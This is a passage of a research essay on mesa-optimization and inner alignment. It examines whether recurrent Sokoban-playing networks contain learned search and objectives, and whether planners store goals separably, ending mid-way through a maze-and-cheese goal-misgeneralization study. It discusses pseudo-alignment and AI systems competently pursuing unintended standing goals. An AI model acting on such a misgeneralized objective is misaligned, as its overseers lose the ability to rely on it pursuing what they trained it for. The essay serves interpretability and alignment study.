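# What Evidence of Learned Planning Implies About Mesa-Objectives and Goals

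## Planning, optimization and the idea of a mesa-objective

In AI safety research, a *mesa-objective* is the objective that a trained model's internal search uses to score its options. It can differ from the objective that engineers used to train the model. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term to describe this possible difference in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a theoretical paper that they called speculative. Researchers have since found planning that nobody programmed inside neural networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Planning here means choosing an action by forming possible sequences of future actions and evaluating their predicted consequences. Whether a network that plans also has its own objective is a separate question, and the answer depends on what training determines.

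### Training as optimization

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Engineers start with random weights and an objective function, a formula that scores how well the network does. For an image classifier, the formula measures how far the network's labels are from the correct ones. In reinforcement learning, the network picks actions, its environment returns rewards, and the score is the expected total reward. An algorithm such as gradient descent then works out which small change to each weight would improve the score, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times.

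The engineers choose the score and the algorithm, but not the computation that the finished weights carry out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A network that training has made good at chess might hold a vast stock of habits, such as moving the rook in positions that look a certain way, or it might run a procedure that tries out moves and works through their consequences. Either kind of network could win the same games.

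Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the *base optimizer* and its criterion the *base objective*. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, they call it a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion it uses to choose among its options is the *mesa-objective*. The prefix is meant as the opposite of *meta*, because the second optimization happens one level below the training process and may be unintended. They also warn against picturing a smaller agent inside the network, since the term refers to the whole network and describes the kind of algorithm it runs.

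The main distinction Hubinger and colleagues draw is between what a system is "optimized to do" and what it "optimizes for", if it optimizes for anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well because its designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself runs no search and pursues no goal. Their other example is evolution, the base optimizer in this case, which to a first approximation selects organisms for genetic fitness. Plants carry out fixed heuristics that selection has tuned, while humans have brains that plan, often for things other than spreading their genes, as when they decide against having children. Hubinger and colleagues offer the evolution example only as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

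A system's behavior can therefore differ from what its programmers want for two reasons. The base objective may fail to capture the programmers' intention, which is the *outer alignment* problem. The mesa-objective may fail to match the base objective, which is the *inner alignment* problem. Only systems with a mesa-objective can have an inner alignment problem.

### The definition of an optimizer

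The idea of a mesa-objective depends on what counts as an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for candidates that do well by an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". A network could meet some of these conditions and fail others.

An optimizer needs a space of candidates to search. Hubinger and colleagues allow these to be possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies, so their definition is broader than planning and would also cover a network that searched over one-shot answers to a question. In planning, the candidates are sequences of future actions.

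The system itself must search that space while it runs, considering several candidates and keeping those that score better. A reflex that always produces the right move fails this condition, because the training process did the selecting beforehand.

The system must also represent the objective explicitly. This condition causes the most trouble in practice because Hubinger and colleagues do not say what makes a representation explicit. A scoring formula in a known place would clearly qualify, but a preference that emerges from how a network's parts interact is much harder to classify. Their example of the human brain suggests a loose reading, because human goals are almost certainly not stored as a formula that could be swapped for another. They concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists and that this would make it hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer.

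The definition is about a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. One can always describe behaviour as if it served some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this the *behavioral objective*, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring an objective from observed actions) would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but knowing this isn't useful.

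In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave a further reason to look inside models. A model with an internal objective and a model made of heuristics can behave identically throughout training and then behave differently in a new situation. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour, so a behavioural account of optimizers might be easier to work with. Hubinger agreed that selection is mostly on behaviour, but replied that when many networks score equally well, training still favours some because of their internal structure (researchers call such leanings inductive biases), and a purely behavioural definition doesn't help identify which ones.

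The 2019 paper gives a toy example in which an agent learns to navigate mazes where every door is red, earning a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the doors, head for the red objects, or get lost. We can't tell which from its training record. If it competently goes for the red objects, Hubinger and colleagues call it *pseudo-aligned*. The broader term "goal misgeneralization" later became common for competent pursuit of an unintended goal despite a correct training reward.

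### Probes and interventions

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information out of those numbers. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a Sokoban-playing network to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The smallest probes had only 160 parameters and used only the activations at that square. They did far better than probes that used the raw board, which is good evidence that the network had already computed this information.

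A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but later layers may never use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed the method's shortcomings early on, and Barez and colleagues restate this central one. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the target or, if it is flexible enough, doing the computation itself. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. A failed probe is also ambiguous, because a weak probe can miss information that is present.

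Experiments have found a gap between the information present in a network and the information it uses. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of steering another Sokoban network of the same design. Altering activations along directions found by a probe for the agent's movements made the agent switch to an action the researchers chose in 20.7% of trials. Altering the specific channels (slices of the network's memory) that the researchers had identified by inspection did so in 53.2%. The probes had spread weight over channels that only correlated with the plan. For box movements, the two methods had similar success rates, at 82.5% and 86.3%.

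Steering of this kind is an intervention in which the researcher changes activations or weights and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues built Sokoban levels with a short path and a long one, then altered the agent's activations to mark squares on the short path as ones it would never step on and to direct it down the long path. The agent took the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. Rerouting a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. Because the researchers predicted the agent's route in advance, these results tie the represented plan to the behaviour in a way that no probe could.

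Interventions can mislead too. If deleting a component has no effect, the component may still have been in use, because another may have taken over its function. An intervention can also push a network into states it would never reach on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric case: if the natural states fill a disc, replacing one coordinate of a state with that of another state can produce a point outside the disc, up to √2 times its radius from the centre. They found such displacement in three widely used methods. It is often harmless, but it sometimes activates a normally dormant pathway, and the network then behaves as the hypothesis predicted for an unrelated reason. Researchers dispute how often this happens. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Makelov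 and colleagues that demonstrated the problem and work by Wu and colleagues that questioned how common it is.

It is also hard to tell how much each component contributes to a network's behavior. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan and Arbour, 2026) shows that activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a network into another, measures a component's own effect mixed with its interactions with other components. In a well-studied circuit of the language model GPT-2, this made some components look irrelevant and others look more important than they were. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with deletions, fresh inputs and control patches of unrelated states. The control patches serve roughly the same purpose as the random changes in the Sokoban experiment.

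Changing an agent's plan so that it takes a longer route shows that the plan controls its steps, but not what goal, if any, the plan serves. To find a goal by intervention, a researcher has to change what the network's plans aim at, without editing the plan itself, and see the network form a new plan to match.

### Seven claims

Saying that a network plans is very different from saying that it has its own objective. The difference can be broken down into seven claims, each of which can be true or false of a given network.

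1. The network represents future actions. Probes can establish this much.
2. These representations drive its behaviour. Here interventions are indispensable.
3. The network compares alternatives by a criterion. It is not enough that one plan forms and the agent follows it. There must be rival candidates, and something must rank them.
4. That criterion is a separable goal representation: an internal state that encodes what the system is trying to bring about, and that someone could change while the rest of the planner keeps working and plans for the new goal.
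5. The search would serve other goals, which makes it *retargetable*. A planner might cope with a goal close to its usual one and fail at anything more remote, so success on claim 4 settles only part of this.
6. The goal is standing. The system carries it from one task or prompt to the next and does not take it from its current input.
7. The goal differs from the base objective.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition covers the first two claims but only part of the third, because a network can evaluate a single plan and fix it where it fails without ranking it against an alternative.

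For a planner to count as a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition, claims 1 to 3 must hold and its objective must be explicitly represented. Claim 4 is one demanding way to meet that last requirement. A network that had an objective, but one entangled with its search process, would fail claim 4 and might still satisfy the definition, depending on how strictly one reads "explicitly". The definition does not require claim 5.

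The worry about AI systems with objectives of their own also requires claims 6 and 7. A system that takes its goal from each request and drops it afterwards can do damage if its user is careless or malicious, but it does not work towards anything between requests. If a system has a standing goal identical to the base objective, the only question is whether the engineers chose a good base objective. The worrying form of the inner alignment problem arises when a goal persists and is the wrong one. Claims 4 and 5 bear on this problem less directly. A separable goal would be easier to find and correct, and a retargetable search would remain competent even if its goal were wrong.

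The claims are not a ladder on which each rung rests on the one below. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that what worries them in the end is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, and they call it unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one. A network of heuristics with no search in it might push steadily towards the wrong outcome, and then claim 3 would be false while the danger was real. So evidence against search inside a network is weaker comfort than it may look, just as evidence for search is weaker grounds for alarm. (They also gave reasons to expect that training would produce mesa-optimizers, chiefly that search copes well with varied environments.)

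### A thermostat, a chess program and a route planner

Some of these claims can be true of a familiar machine while others are false. A traditional chess program, for example, has a search and a scoring function that programmers wrote by hand.

| Claim | Thermostat | Chess program | Route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Represents future actions | no | yes | yes |
| 2. They drive behaviour | no | yes | yes |
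| 3. Compares alternatives by a criterion | no | yes | yes |
| 4. Separable goal representation | a set temperature, but no planner | the scoring function | the destination |
| 5. Search would serve other goals | no search | within chess | anywhere on the map |
| 6. Standing goal | yes | yes | no |
| 7. Goal differs from base objective | no training | no training | no training |

Of the three, the thermostat's goal is the easiest to locate. Turning the dial changes the temperature the room settles at without changing the wiring, and the setting persists from day to day. But the thermostat does not plan or compare alternatives. It only switches the heating on when the room is too cold. A clear goal representation, even a persistent one, is therefore not evidence of search.

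The chess program is an optimizer under the 2019 definition because it generates sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move that comes out best. If programmers reverse the sign of the score, the same search will play to lose. But a search that serves many goals inside one small domain may serve none outside it, and the chess program can't pursue goals such as booking a flight. It also has a standing goal, since it tries to win every game without being asked. Few people find this alarming because a standing goal matters in proportion to what the system can affect.

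The route planner does best on claim 5 because it can find a way to any destination it is given. It doesn't keep the destination once the trip is over. The user supplies the destination, but the program may choose fast routes over scenic ones by default on every trip. A system can therefore borrow its goal from the request and still apply a standing criterion for how to reach it.

Claim 7 does not apply to any of the three, because people wrote them and no training process scored them. It can apply once a program has learned parts. Hubinger and colleagues note that the strongest Go, chess and shogi programs at the time combined a hand-coded tree search with learned heuristics. Such a program is not a mesa-optimizer, because training did not produce its search. But its evaluation of positions does come from training, and may favor a feature that merely accompanied winning in the games it learned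 from. In a Sokoban network trained by reinforcement learning alone, training would have to produce both the search and the criterion, and a programmer could not look up either one in the code.

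## Whether the Sokoban planner counts as a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) claim in *Interpreting learned search* to have found both a learned search and a learned criterion inside a Sokoban network. They presented another version of the paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They point out that there were no examples of a mesa-optimizer when Hubinger and colleagues coined the term. Other researchers later argued that transformers, the kind of network behind language models, carry out a form of linear regression internally, but Taufeeque and colleagues call that "hardly agentic". They write that their own network "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative."

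This is the strongest claim made about the Sokoban planners. Most of it holds up, but whether one part is true depends on what "explicitly represented" means in the 2019 definition.

### The game and the network

Each training level is a 10 by 10 grid with a wall around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square up, down, left or right, and stepping into a box pushes it one square further if nothing is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

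The reward is −0.1 for every step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and +10 for solving the level. A solution in T steps that never takes a box off a target therefore earns 4 + 10 − 0.1T. Solving the level in as few steps as possible maximizes the reward.

The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has about 1.28 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as the small version of GPT-2. It is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters, called kernels, to every square and its neighbours. It is also recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one move to the next. The memory has 96 channels spread over three layers, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a "tick".

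Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network trained for two billion steps on 900,000 levels. The training was model-free, meaning the engineers gave the network neither a model of how moves change the board nor a planning routine.

The network's behaviour had suggested planning for years. Guez and colleagues showed their network the opening position ten times before letting it move, and its solve rate rose by 4.7%. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, found that such a network often makes pointless moves at the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post by the same group at FAR.AI, adds that 75% of the loops the network walked in its first five steps disappeared when the researchers gave it time to compute before it moved. The network seems to walk these loops to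 get more time to compute.

The post already called the network a mesa-optimizer. A reader objected that the network might be using the extra time to extract more complex features from the current position, as a deeper network without a memory would, and not to search, which the 2019 definition requires. One of the researchers, replying to a different comment, called the network a really good candidate and said that it remained to be seen "exactly how good". Answering the objection required working out what the network does with the extra time.

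### How the network finds a route

The network stores its plan in channels that hold a number for each square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues call 59 of the 96 channels *path channels*. In the simplest of them, a high number at a square means that a box there will later move in the channel's direction, and a chain of such squares traces a route. Twenty of the path channels track boxes, ten track the player, and 29 combine several directions.

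Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves up to about fifty steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions at different times. A long-term channel holds the later move until the first box has passed, and then the move appears in the short-term channel.

The kernels that read the board start routes from both ends, marking a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading into each target. The *plan extension kernels* then lengthen these marks one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. Some continue a route in a straight line and others start a turn. The straight-line kernels have larger weights, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it.

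Walls and targets stop a route from growing by contributing negative numbers at the squares it would otherwise spread into. The kernels mostly extend routes to squares that a legal move could reach next, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as a transition model, meaning a model of how actions change the game state.

Negative activations also remove bad routes. In one specially built level, a route growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It went straight, hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. The second wall produced a strong negative activation, which the extension kernels carried back along the route just as they normally carry positive activation. This weakened the route at the junction, and the alternative there grew until it met the route coming from the box.

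To check whether negative activations weaken a plan, the researchers forced the activations at the wall squares to be positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. Flipping the sign stopped the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term channels. The researchers attribute the lower figure to negative activation having other uses in the short-term channels.

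The planner still has to choose between routes that both work. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, so the direction with the strongest activation suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. They built a level with two equally good routes, one going down then right and the other right then down. Both appeared in the memory at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had eliminated the other. When they deleted the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

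The network then copies the chosen box routes into the player's channels, offset by one square because the player has to stand behind the box. Those channels also extend a path from the player to the box. Another set of channels picks out the move at the player's current square, which becomes the action.

Four more networks trained from different random starting weights developed the same kinds of path channels and extension kernels, and most also had the winner-takes-all pattern.

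### Whether the plan controls the moves

Rerouting experiments that Bush and colleagues ran on a separate network of the same design give a first answer. They used 200 levels in which the player had a choice of paths (Agent-Shortcut) and 200 in which one box did (Box-Shortcut). They made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 original levels.

The intervention closed off the short route at every step, but pointed the agent down the long one only until the player or the box had set off along it. It counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The baseline used vectors from randomly initialized probes.

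| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut, trained probe | Agent-Shortcut, random probe | Box-Shortcut, trained probe | Box-Shortcut, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes are a noisy baseline. In Agent-Shortcut levels, their success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five probes, so some random vectors must have worked much better than others. The Box-Shortcut result in the first layer is the weakest of the six. In the third layer, though, the trained vectors rerouted a box four times out of five, while random vectors almost never did. This is hard to explain unless the network uses these marks to decide where boxes go.

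Taufeeque and colleagues tested instead whether the network needs the plan it has built up over previous steps. They replaced the contents of chosen channels with what the network would have computed from the previous position alone, starting with a blank memory. This keeps quick reactions but removes anything accumulated over a longer period. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

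Part of that gap could come from wiping different numbers of channels, so the researchers also wiped 37 path channels chosen at random. The solve rate fell by 41.3%, about four times the 10.5% drop from wiping the 37 other channels. The plan is therefore mostly in the path channels, but the network carries some information from one step to the next outside them.

Editing channels can also make the agent take a different action. In a test over 10,000 moves, edits to the two sets of channels that hold the next action worked 98.9% and 99.7% of the time, as you'd expect, since those channels sit just before the output. The plan is in the box and player path channels, and editing those together worked 88.1% of the time.

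### Candidates, search and selection

The first requirement of the 2019 definition is a space of candidates, and the Sokoban network's candidates are possible routes for boxes. In the level with two equally good routes, the network's memory held both at once. In the level with the dead end, one route replaced another. A network that had only learned to recognise positions and produce moves would have no use for rejected routes.

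Taufeeque and colleagues found no unified representation of whole future positions like the ones a chess program scores. Their network treats each box separately and builds routes out of pieces that may contradict one another until the winner-takes-all mechanism settles the conflict. I don't think this disqualifies the network as a mesa-optimizer, since the 2019 definition is loose about what the candidates in a search can be.

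The search also happens while the network runs, with its weights fixed. Bush and colleagues gave their agent 15 extra ticks of computation by holding it still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, and used probes to read its plan after each tick. The plans predicted the agent's later actions more accurately as the ticks went on. During training, the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time at about the same point as the plan representations appeared.

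This mostly answers the objection that the network is doing feature extraction rather than search. The two aren't exclusive, since a deep network without a memory could in principle do the same computation layer by layer. But this network is searching in the ordinary sense, because the feature it extracts is a route, which it finds by growing routes, dropping the blocked ones and choosing among those left.

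The network also selects by a criterion, taking the direction with the strongest activation at each square. The remaining question is whether activation strength amounts to an objective.

### The dispute over "explicitly represented"

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given position. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations of the path channels work like a value function. Targets and boxes start the activations, walls lower them, the extension kernels spread them along routes, and the route with the strongest activations is kept. They conclude that the network has a "learned value function" that differs from the training reward "in benign ways".

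The reward penalizes every step, but the planner's path channels do not encode how long a plan is. To test this, the researchers wrote two routes from a box to a target directly into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares still to fill in. The network completed both, then kept the longer route and erased the shorter one, because the longer one arrived at the target with a higher activation. When the researchers left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network kept the short one.

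The first choice was a mistake under the training reward, because the longer route takes at least six more steps, which lowers the reward by at least 0.6. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network prefers the plan that is closest to being complete. Routes grow at a limited speed, so in normal play the shorter one is usually complete first, which makes the network look as though it prefers short routes.

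The test was artificial. The network would rarely have a long route and a short one equally near completion, so I don't think the experiment shows that the network often wastes steps. It is better evidence of what the selection responds to, because the result changed as predicted when the researchers altered one number.

The case for calling this an objective is that the activations determine which plan survives, that they sit in channels the researchers have identified, and that changing them changes the plan. That fits what Hubinger and colleagues mean by a mesa-objective. An objective can also be all or nothing, as the reward was in their red-door mazes. "This box has an open route to a target" would be just as simple an objective, and the network does tend to keep routes that satisfy it and drop routes that don't.

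The case against counting the planner as a mesa-optimizer is that it has no scoring function separate from the plan. The same activations encode where the box will go and how good the route is, and nothing in the network takes a finished plan and returns a score. In the 13-step experiment, the two routes were the same in both versions of the test, but their ranking flipped depending on how many squares were missing at the start. An objective over plans would have ranked them the same way both times, so the activations partly reflect how the network built the route.

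An algorithm can have a preference without representing it. Breadth-first search, for example, explores a grid outward from the start, one step at a time in all directions, and stops when it reaches the goal. It always finds a shortest path without comparing the lengths of two paths, because its preference for short paths comes from the order in which it explores. The Sokoban network's preference for short routes seems to be of this kind. Taufeeque and colleagues locate it "purely" in the extension kernels.

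Like many networks trained by reinforcement learning, the planner has a critic, a separate output that predicts future reward and helps with training. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably works by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network computes something that reflects the step penalty but doesn't use it to choose between routes. A mesa-objective has to guide that choice, so the critic's estimate wouldn't count as one.

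I find the case against convincing on path length. The network has no objective that favors shorter routes, but its way of growing routes usually produces short ones. The case for is stronger on whether a route is open or blocked, because walls and targets feed directly into the activations that decide the outcome. Even there, calling the objective "explicitly represented" is a stretch if that means it exists apart from the process that uses it. The network qualifies if the phrase only means that researchers can find and read off the quantity that selects the plans.

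Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues are more cautious in some places than in others. Their paper mostly calls the activations "analogous to" a value function. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, list "sort of a value function" among the things they can identify, and the same slide calls the network a "Concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". Both descriptions are reasonable, but the second requires the looser reading of the definition.

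### Optimization as a matter of degree

Some researchers think mesa-optimization is a matter of degree rather than something a network either does or doesn't do. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a 2022 research training programme, argues that networks will contain a messy mix of heuristics with some search-like parts. It compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who probably isn't searching through a tree of moves but uses heuristics shaped by years of doing so.

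The post also points out that the 2019 definition is too broad if read literally. One could argue that a transformer's attention layers "search" because they scan and reweigh many inputs, but this does little to show whether the model is dangerous. The post is most concerned with long-term planning that could lead to harm. The Sokoban network ranks low by that standard because it plans about fifty moves ahead inside a walled grid.

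The post's argument may not apply to the Sokoban network, because that network is recurrent. The post predicted that even networks trained to solve mazes or play chess would not repeat the same procedure as a textbook algorithm does. The Sokoban network does repeat one, using the same kernels to extend routes at each tick. But the prediction was based on networks that run straight from input to output, where repeating a procedure means building a copy of it in several layers. According to the post, the argument would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence.

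According to the post, there is probably no clear cut-off between models that optimize and models that don't, although behaviour could jump sharply. Taufeeque and colleagues found a fairly sharp change within a single training run. The winner-takes-all pattern, which the network uses to choose between routes, formed between about 10 million and 19 million steps, in the first 1% of training, and then only got stronger. The ability it contributes to may still be a matter of degree.

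A related distinction clarifies what the degrees might measure. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the AI company Conjecture, Beren separates two ways of getting good answers. Direct optimization works out an answer for each new situation, as a chess engine does when it searches through moves. Amortised optimization does most of the computation in advance, by training a function that goes straight from situations to good answers and takes little compute to use. A follow-up post, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, suggests treating these as two ends of a spectrum, which suits the Sokoban network better than two separate categories.

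Model-free reinforcement learning is a form of amortised optimization, so the Sokoban network is a case of amortised training producing some direct optimization. Beren's post describes mesa-optimization in these terms and says the main obstacle is probably architecture, because direct optimization needs many iterations and most networks at the time had no recurrence. The Sokoban network is recurrent and learned to iterate.

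The Sokoban network behaves only partly like a direct optimizer. It works out routes for levels it has never seen, and extra time helps. But a direct optimizer with unlimited time would find the best solution, while this network settles on whichever route connects most strongly. Its activations also fade over long distances, which limits it on larger boards, and its preference for straight lines is fixed in the weights. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also found that the benefit of extra time appears early in training, then slowly fades only on the easier levels. The network may have come to handle those levels by habit, or it may have become faster at planning them.

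If optimization comes in degrees, "in the affirmative" is not a detailed enough answer. The network does a good deal of direct optimization over box routes, and its criterion is only partly distinct from the machinery that builds the routes. In the comments on *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, one reader was less interested in how much mesa-optimization is going on than in what kinds of cognitive work a system does and towards what ends. A co-author agreed, and I think that question is more useful here too.

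### What the researchers can't explain

Taufeeque and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering. They studied one network design and one game, and note that a transformer, for example, might learn a different algorithm. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Some of these seem to matter on harder levels, so they call these heuristics, but they cannot say what they do.

Some of the network's unexplained behaviour concerns which plan it chooses, which bears directly on whether it has an objective. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another, and comes back to the first, which saves steps. The researchers don't know how it decides when to switch. The network might be sensitive to the total number of steps in some way that the path channels don't show.

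Other choices look arbitrary, since moving the player one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can change which plan the planner chooses, and the new choice doesn't match the best plan. Routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other.

The researchers are confident that the unlabelled channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels. If they are right, anything else that influences the choice of plan does so by strengthening or weakening the activations in those channels. They haven't worked out what any such influence responds to.

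## Whether a planner holds its goal in a separate part

The Sokoban network ranks routes with the same activations that build them, so it has no separate part for choosing between routes. It might still store its goal, getting the boxes onto the targets, separately from the machinery that finds routes, as a satnav stores a destination. An engineer could then find the goal, read it and perhaps replace it. If the goal is instead spread through the whole planner, changing what the system aims for may mean retraining it.

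### The test, and two programs that take it

A goal is separable if someone can change it and the rest of the planner then works towards the new one. Researchers can test this by changing only the state that seems to hold the goal and checking whether the system plans competently for the new goal. If its behaviour stays the same, the state did not hold the goal, or held only part of it. If the system can no longer plan competently, the state also had another function.

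Suppose a piece on a 3 by 3 grid has to reach the top right square, moving one square at a time around a wall on the middle square. Program A stores the name of the goal square. Before each move, it searches for the shortest path from the piece to that square and takes the first step. If two paths tie, it prefers up, then right, then down, then left. Program B uses a table with one move for each square, which a programmer worked out in advance for the top-right goal. It stores no goal and runs no search.

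The two programs make the same move from every square, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them play. Changing the goal to the bottom right would mean changing one stored value in Program A.

| Piece is at | Both programs, goal top right | Program A, goal bottom right |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | right | right |
| Top middle | right | right |
| Top right | stay | down |
| Middle left | up | down |
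| Middle right | up | down |
| Bottom left | up | right |
| Bottom middle | right | right |
| Bottom right | up | stay |

From the bottom left, Program A now goes right twice and stops. Program B has no stored value to change. Even if its programmer wrote "goal: top right" above the table, editing that line changes no move, and the piece still goes up, up, right, right to the old goal. To redirect Program B, someone has to recompute the table, which changes five of its eight entries.

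Someone could also change a single entry in Program B's table so that the piece goes right from the bottom left. It then travels right, right, up, up and still reaches the top right, by the other side of the ring. The experiments that rerouted the Sokoban agent similarly changed the plan without changing the aim of the planning. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that when they stopped forcing a worse plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed that.

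Learned systems can fall between these two programs. Suppose Program A's search tried only moves up and right, because reaching its top-right goal never required any others. If its goal were changed to the bottom right, the program would succeed from the bottom left but fail from the top right, where the route goes down. The goal would be separate, but the search would still be fitted to the old goal. One successful edit is therefore weak evidence, and a good test needs many goals and starting points.

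### Input, activations and weights

A system's goal can be part of its input. In Sokoban, the network receives an image of the board at every step, and the targets are coloured squares in that image. Their positions are different on every level.

A planner's goal can also be represented in its activations. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled eight of the Sokoban network's 96 channels "entity" channels. These are mostly active on target squares, though some also respond to boxes or to the player.

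The remaining place for a goal is the weights, which can hold it as a rule such as "push boxes to targets". This rule may consist only of certain kernels responding to a target by starting a route next to it, without any single number in the network representing the rule.

If a target on the board is moved and the agent pushes a box to the new place, the network must be reading the goal from the board, but this doesn't show that its weights contain a rule that anyone could find or change. An enormous table of boards and moves would pass the same test. To test for the rule, a researcher would have to keep the board the same, make the network pursue a different goal, such as clearing every box off the targets, and check that it plans well for that goal.

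Activations are harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher edits a channel so that it marks a target on an empty square, and the agent pushes a box there. The edit may only have changed the network's record of where the target is, as redrawing the board would, and not its rule of pushing boxes onto targets. This matters for mesa-objectives because the rule stays the same when the targets change between levels. A goal that lasts across levels would have to be in the weights or in some memory that outlasts the task.

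In *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, engineers deliberately give the agent a description of its goal along with its view of the world. The agent trains on many goals or learns to reach one that the engineers specify. To test how good the description has to be, *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes each goal in a maze by its exact shortest-path distances from a set of landmarks, then gradually corrupts the description without changing the learning algorithm. This changes only the goal description, but because engineers built the separate goal input, the experiment can't show that an agent would develop a separate part for its goal on its own.

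Even when an agent has a built-in goal, it acts on that goal through learned representations. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied an agent that learns a representation of each place and heads for places whose representation resembles the goal's. When the researchers gave a patch of one room the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured into the patch, even on runs where it later reached the real goal. The goal in its input had not changed, so an agent may not go where its input goal would suggest.

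### The maze network and its cheese channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the main direct experiment on a goal that nobody built into the network. The network steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained it, along with 14 others, for earlier research on goal misgeneralization. It has 3.5 million parameters in 15 convolutional layers. It takes a small colour image of the maze and picks one of five actions (four moves and doing nothing).

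The training used 100,000 generated mazes and 200 million steps. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, and the mouse always started at the bottom left. Going to the cheese therefore earned almost the same reward as going to the top right.

When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. They collected 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right that often. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The straight-line distance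 from the fork to the cheese had an effect even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. That distance is irrelevant to an efficient mouse, which has to go around walls, so the network seems to respond to cheese that merely looks close. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which.

The researchers then looked for a representation of the cheese inside the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. They picked out by eye eleven channels that had high values where the cheese was.

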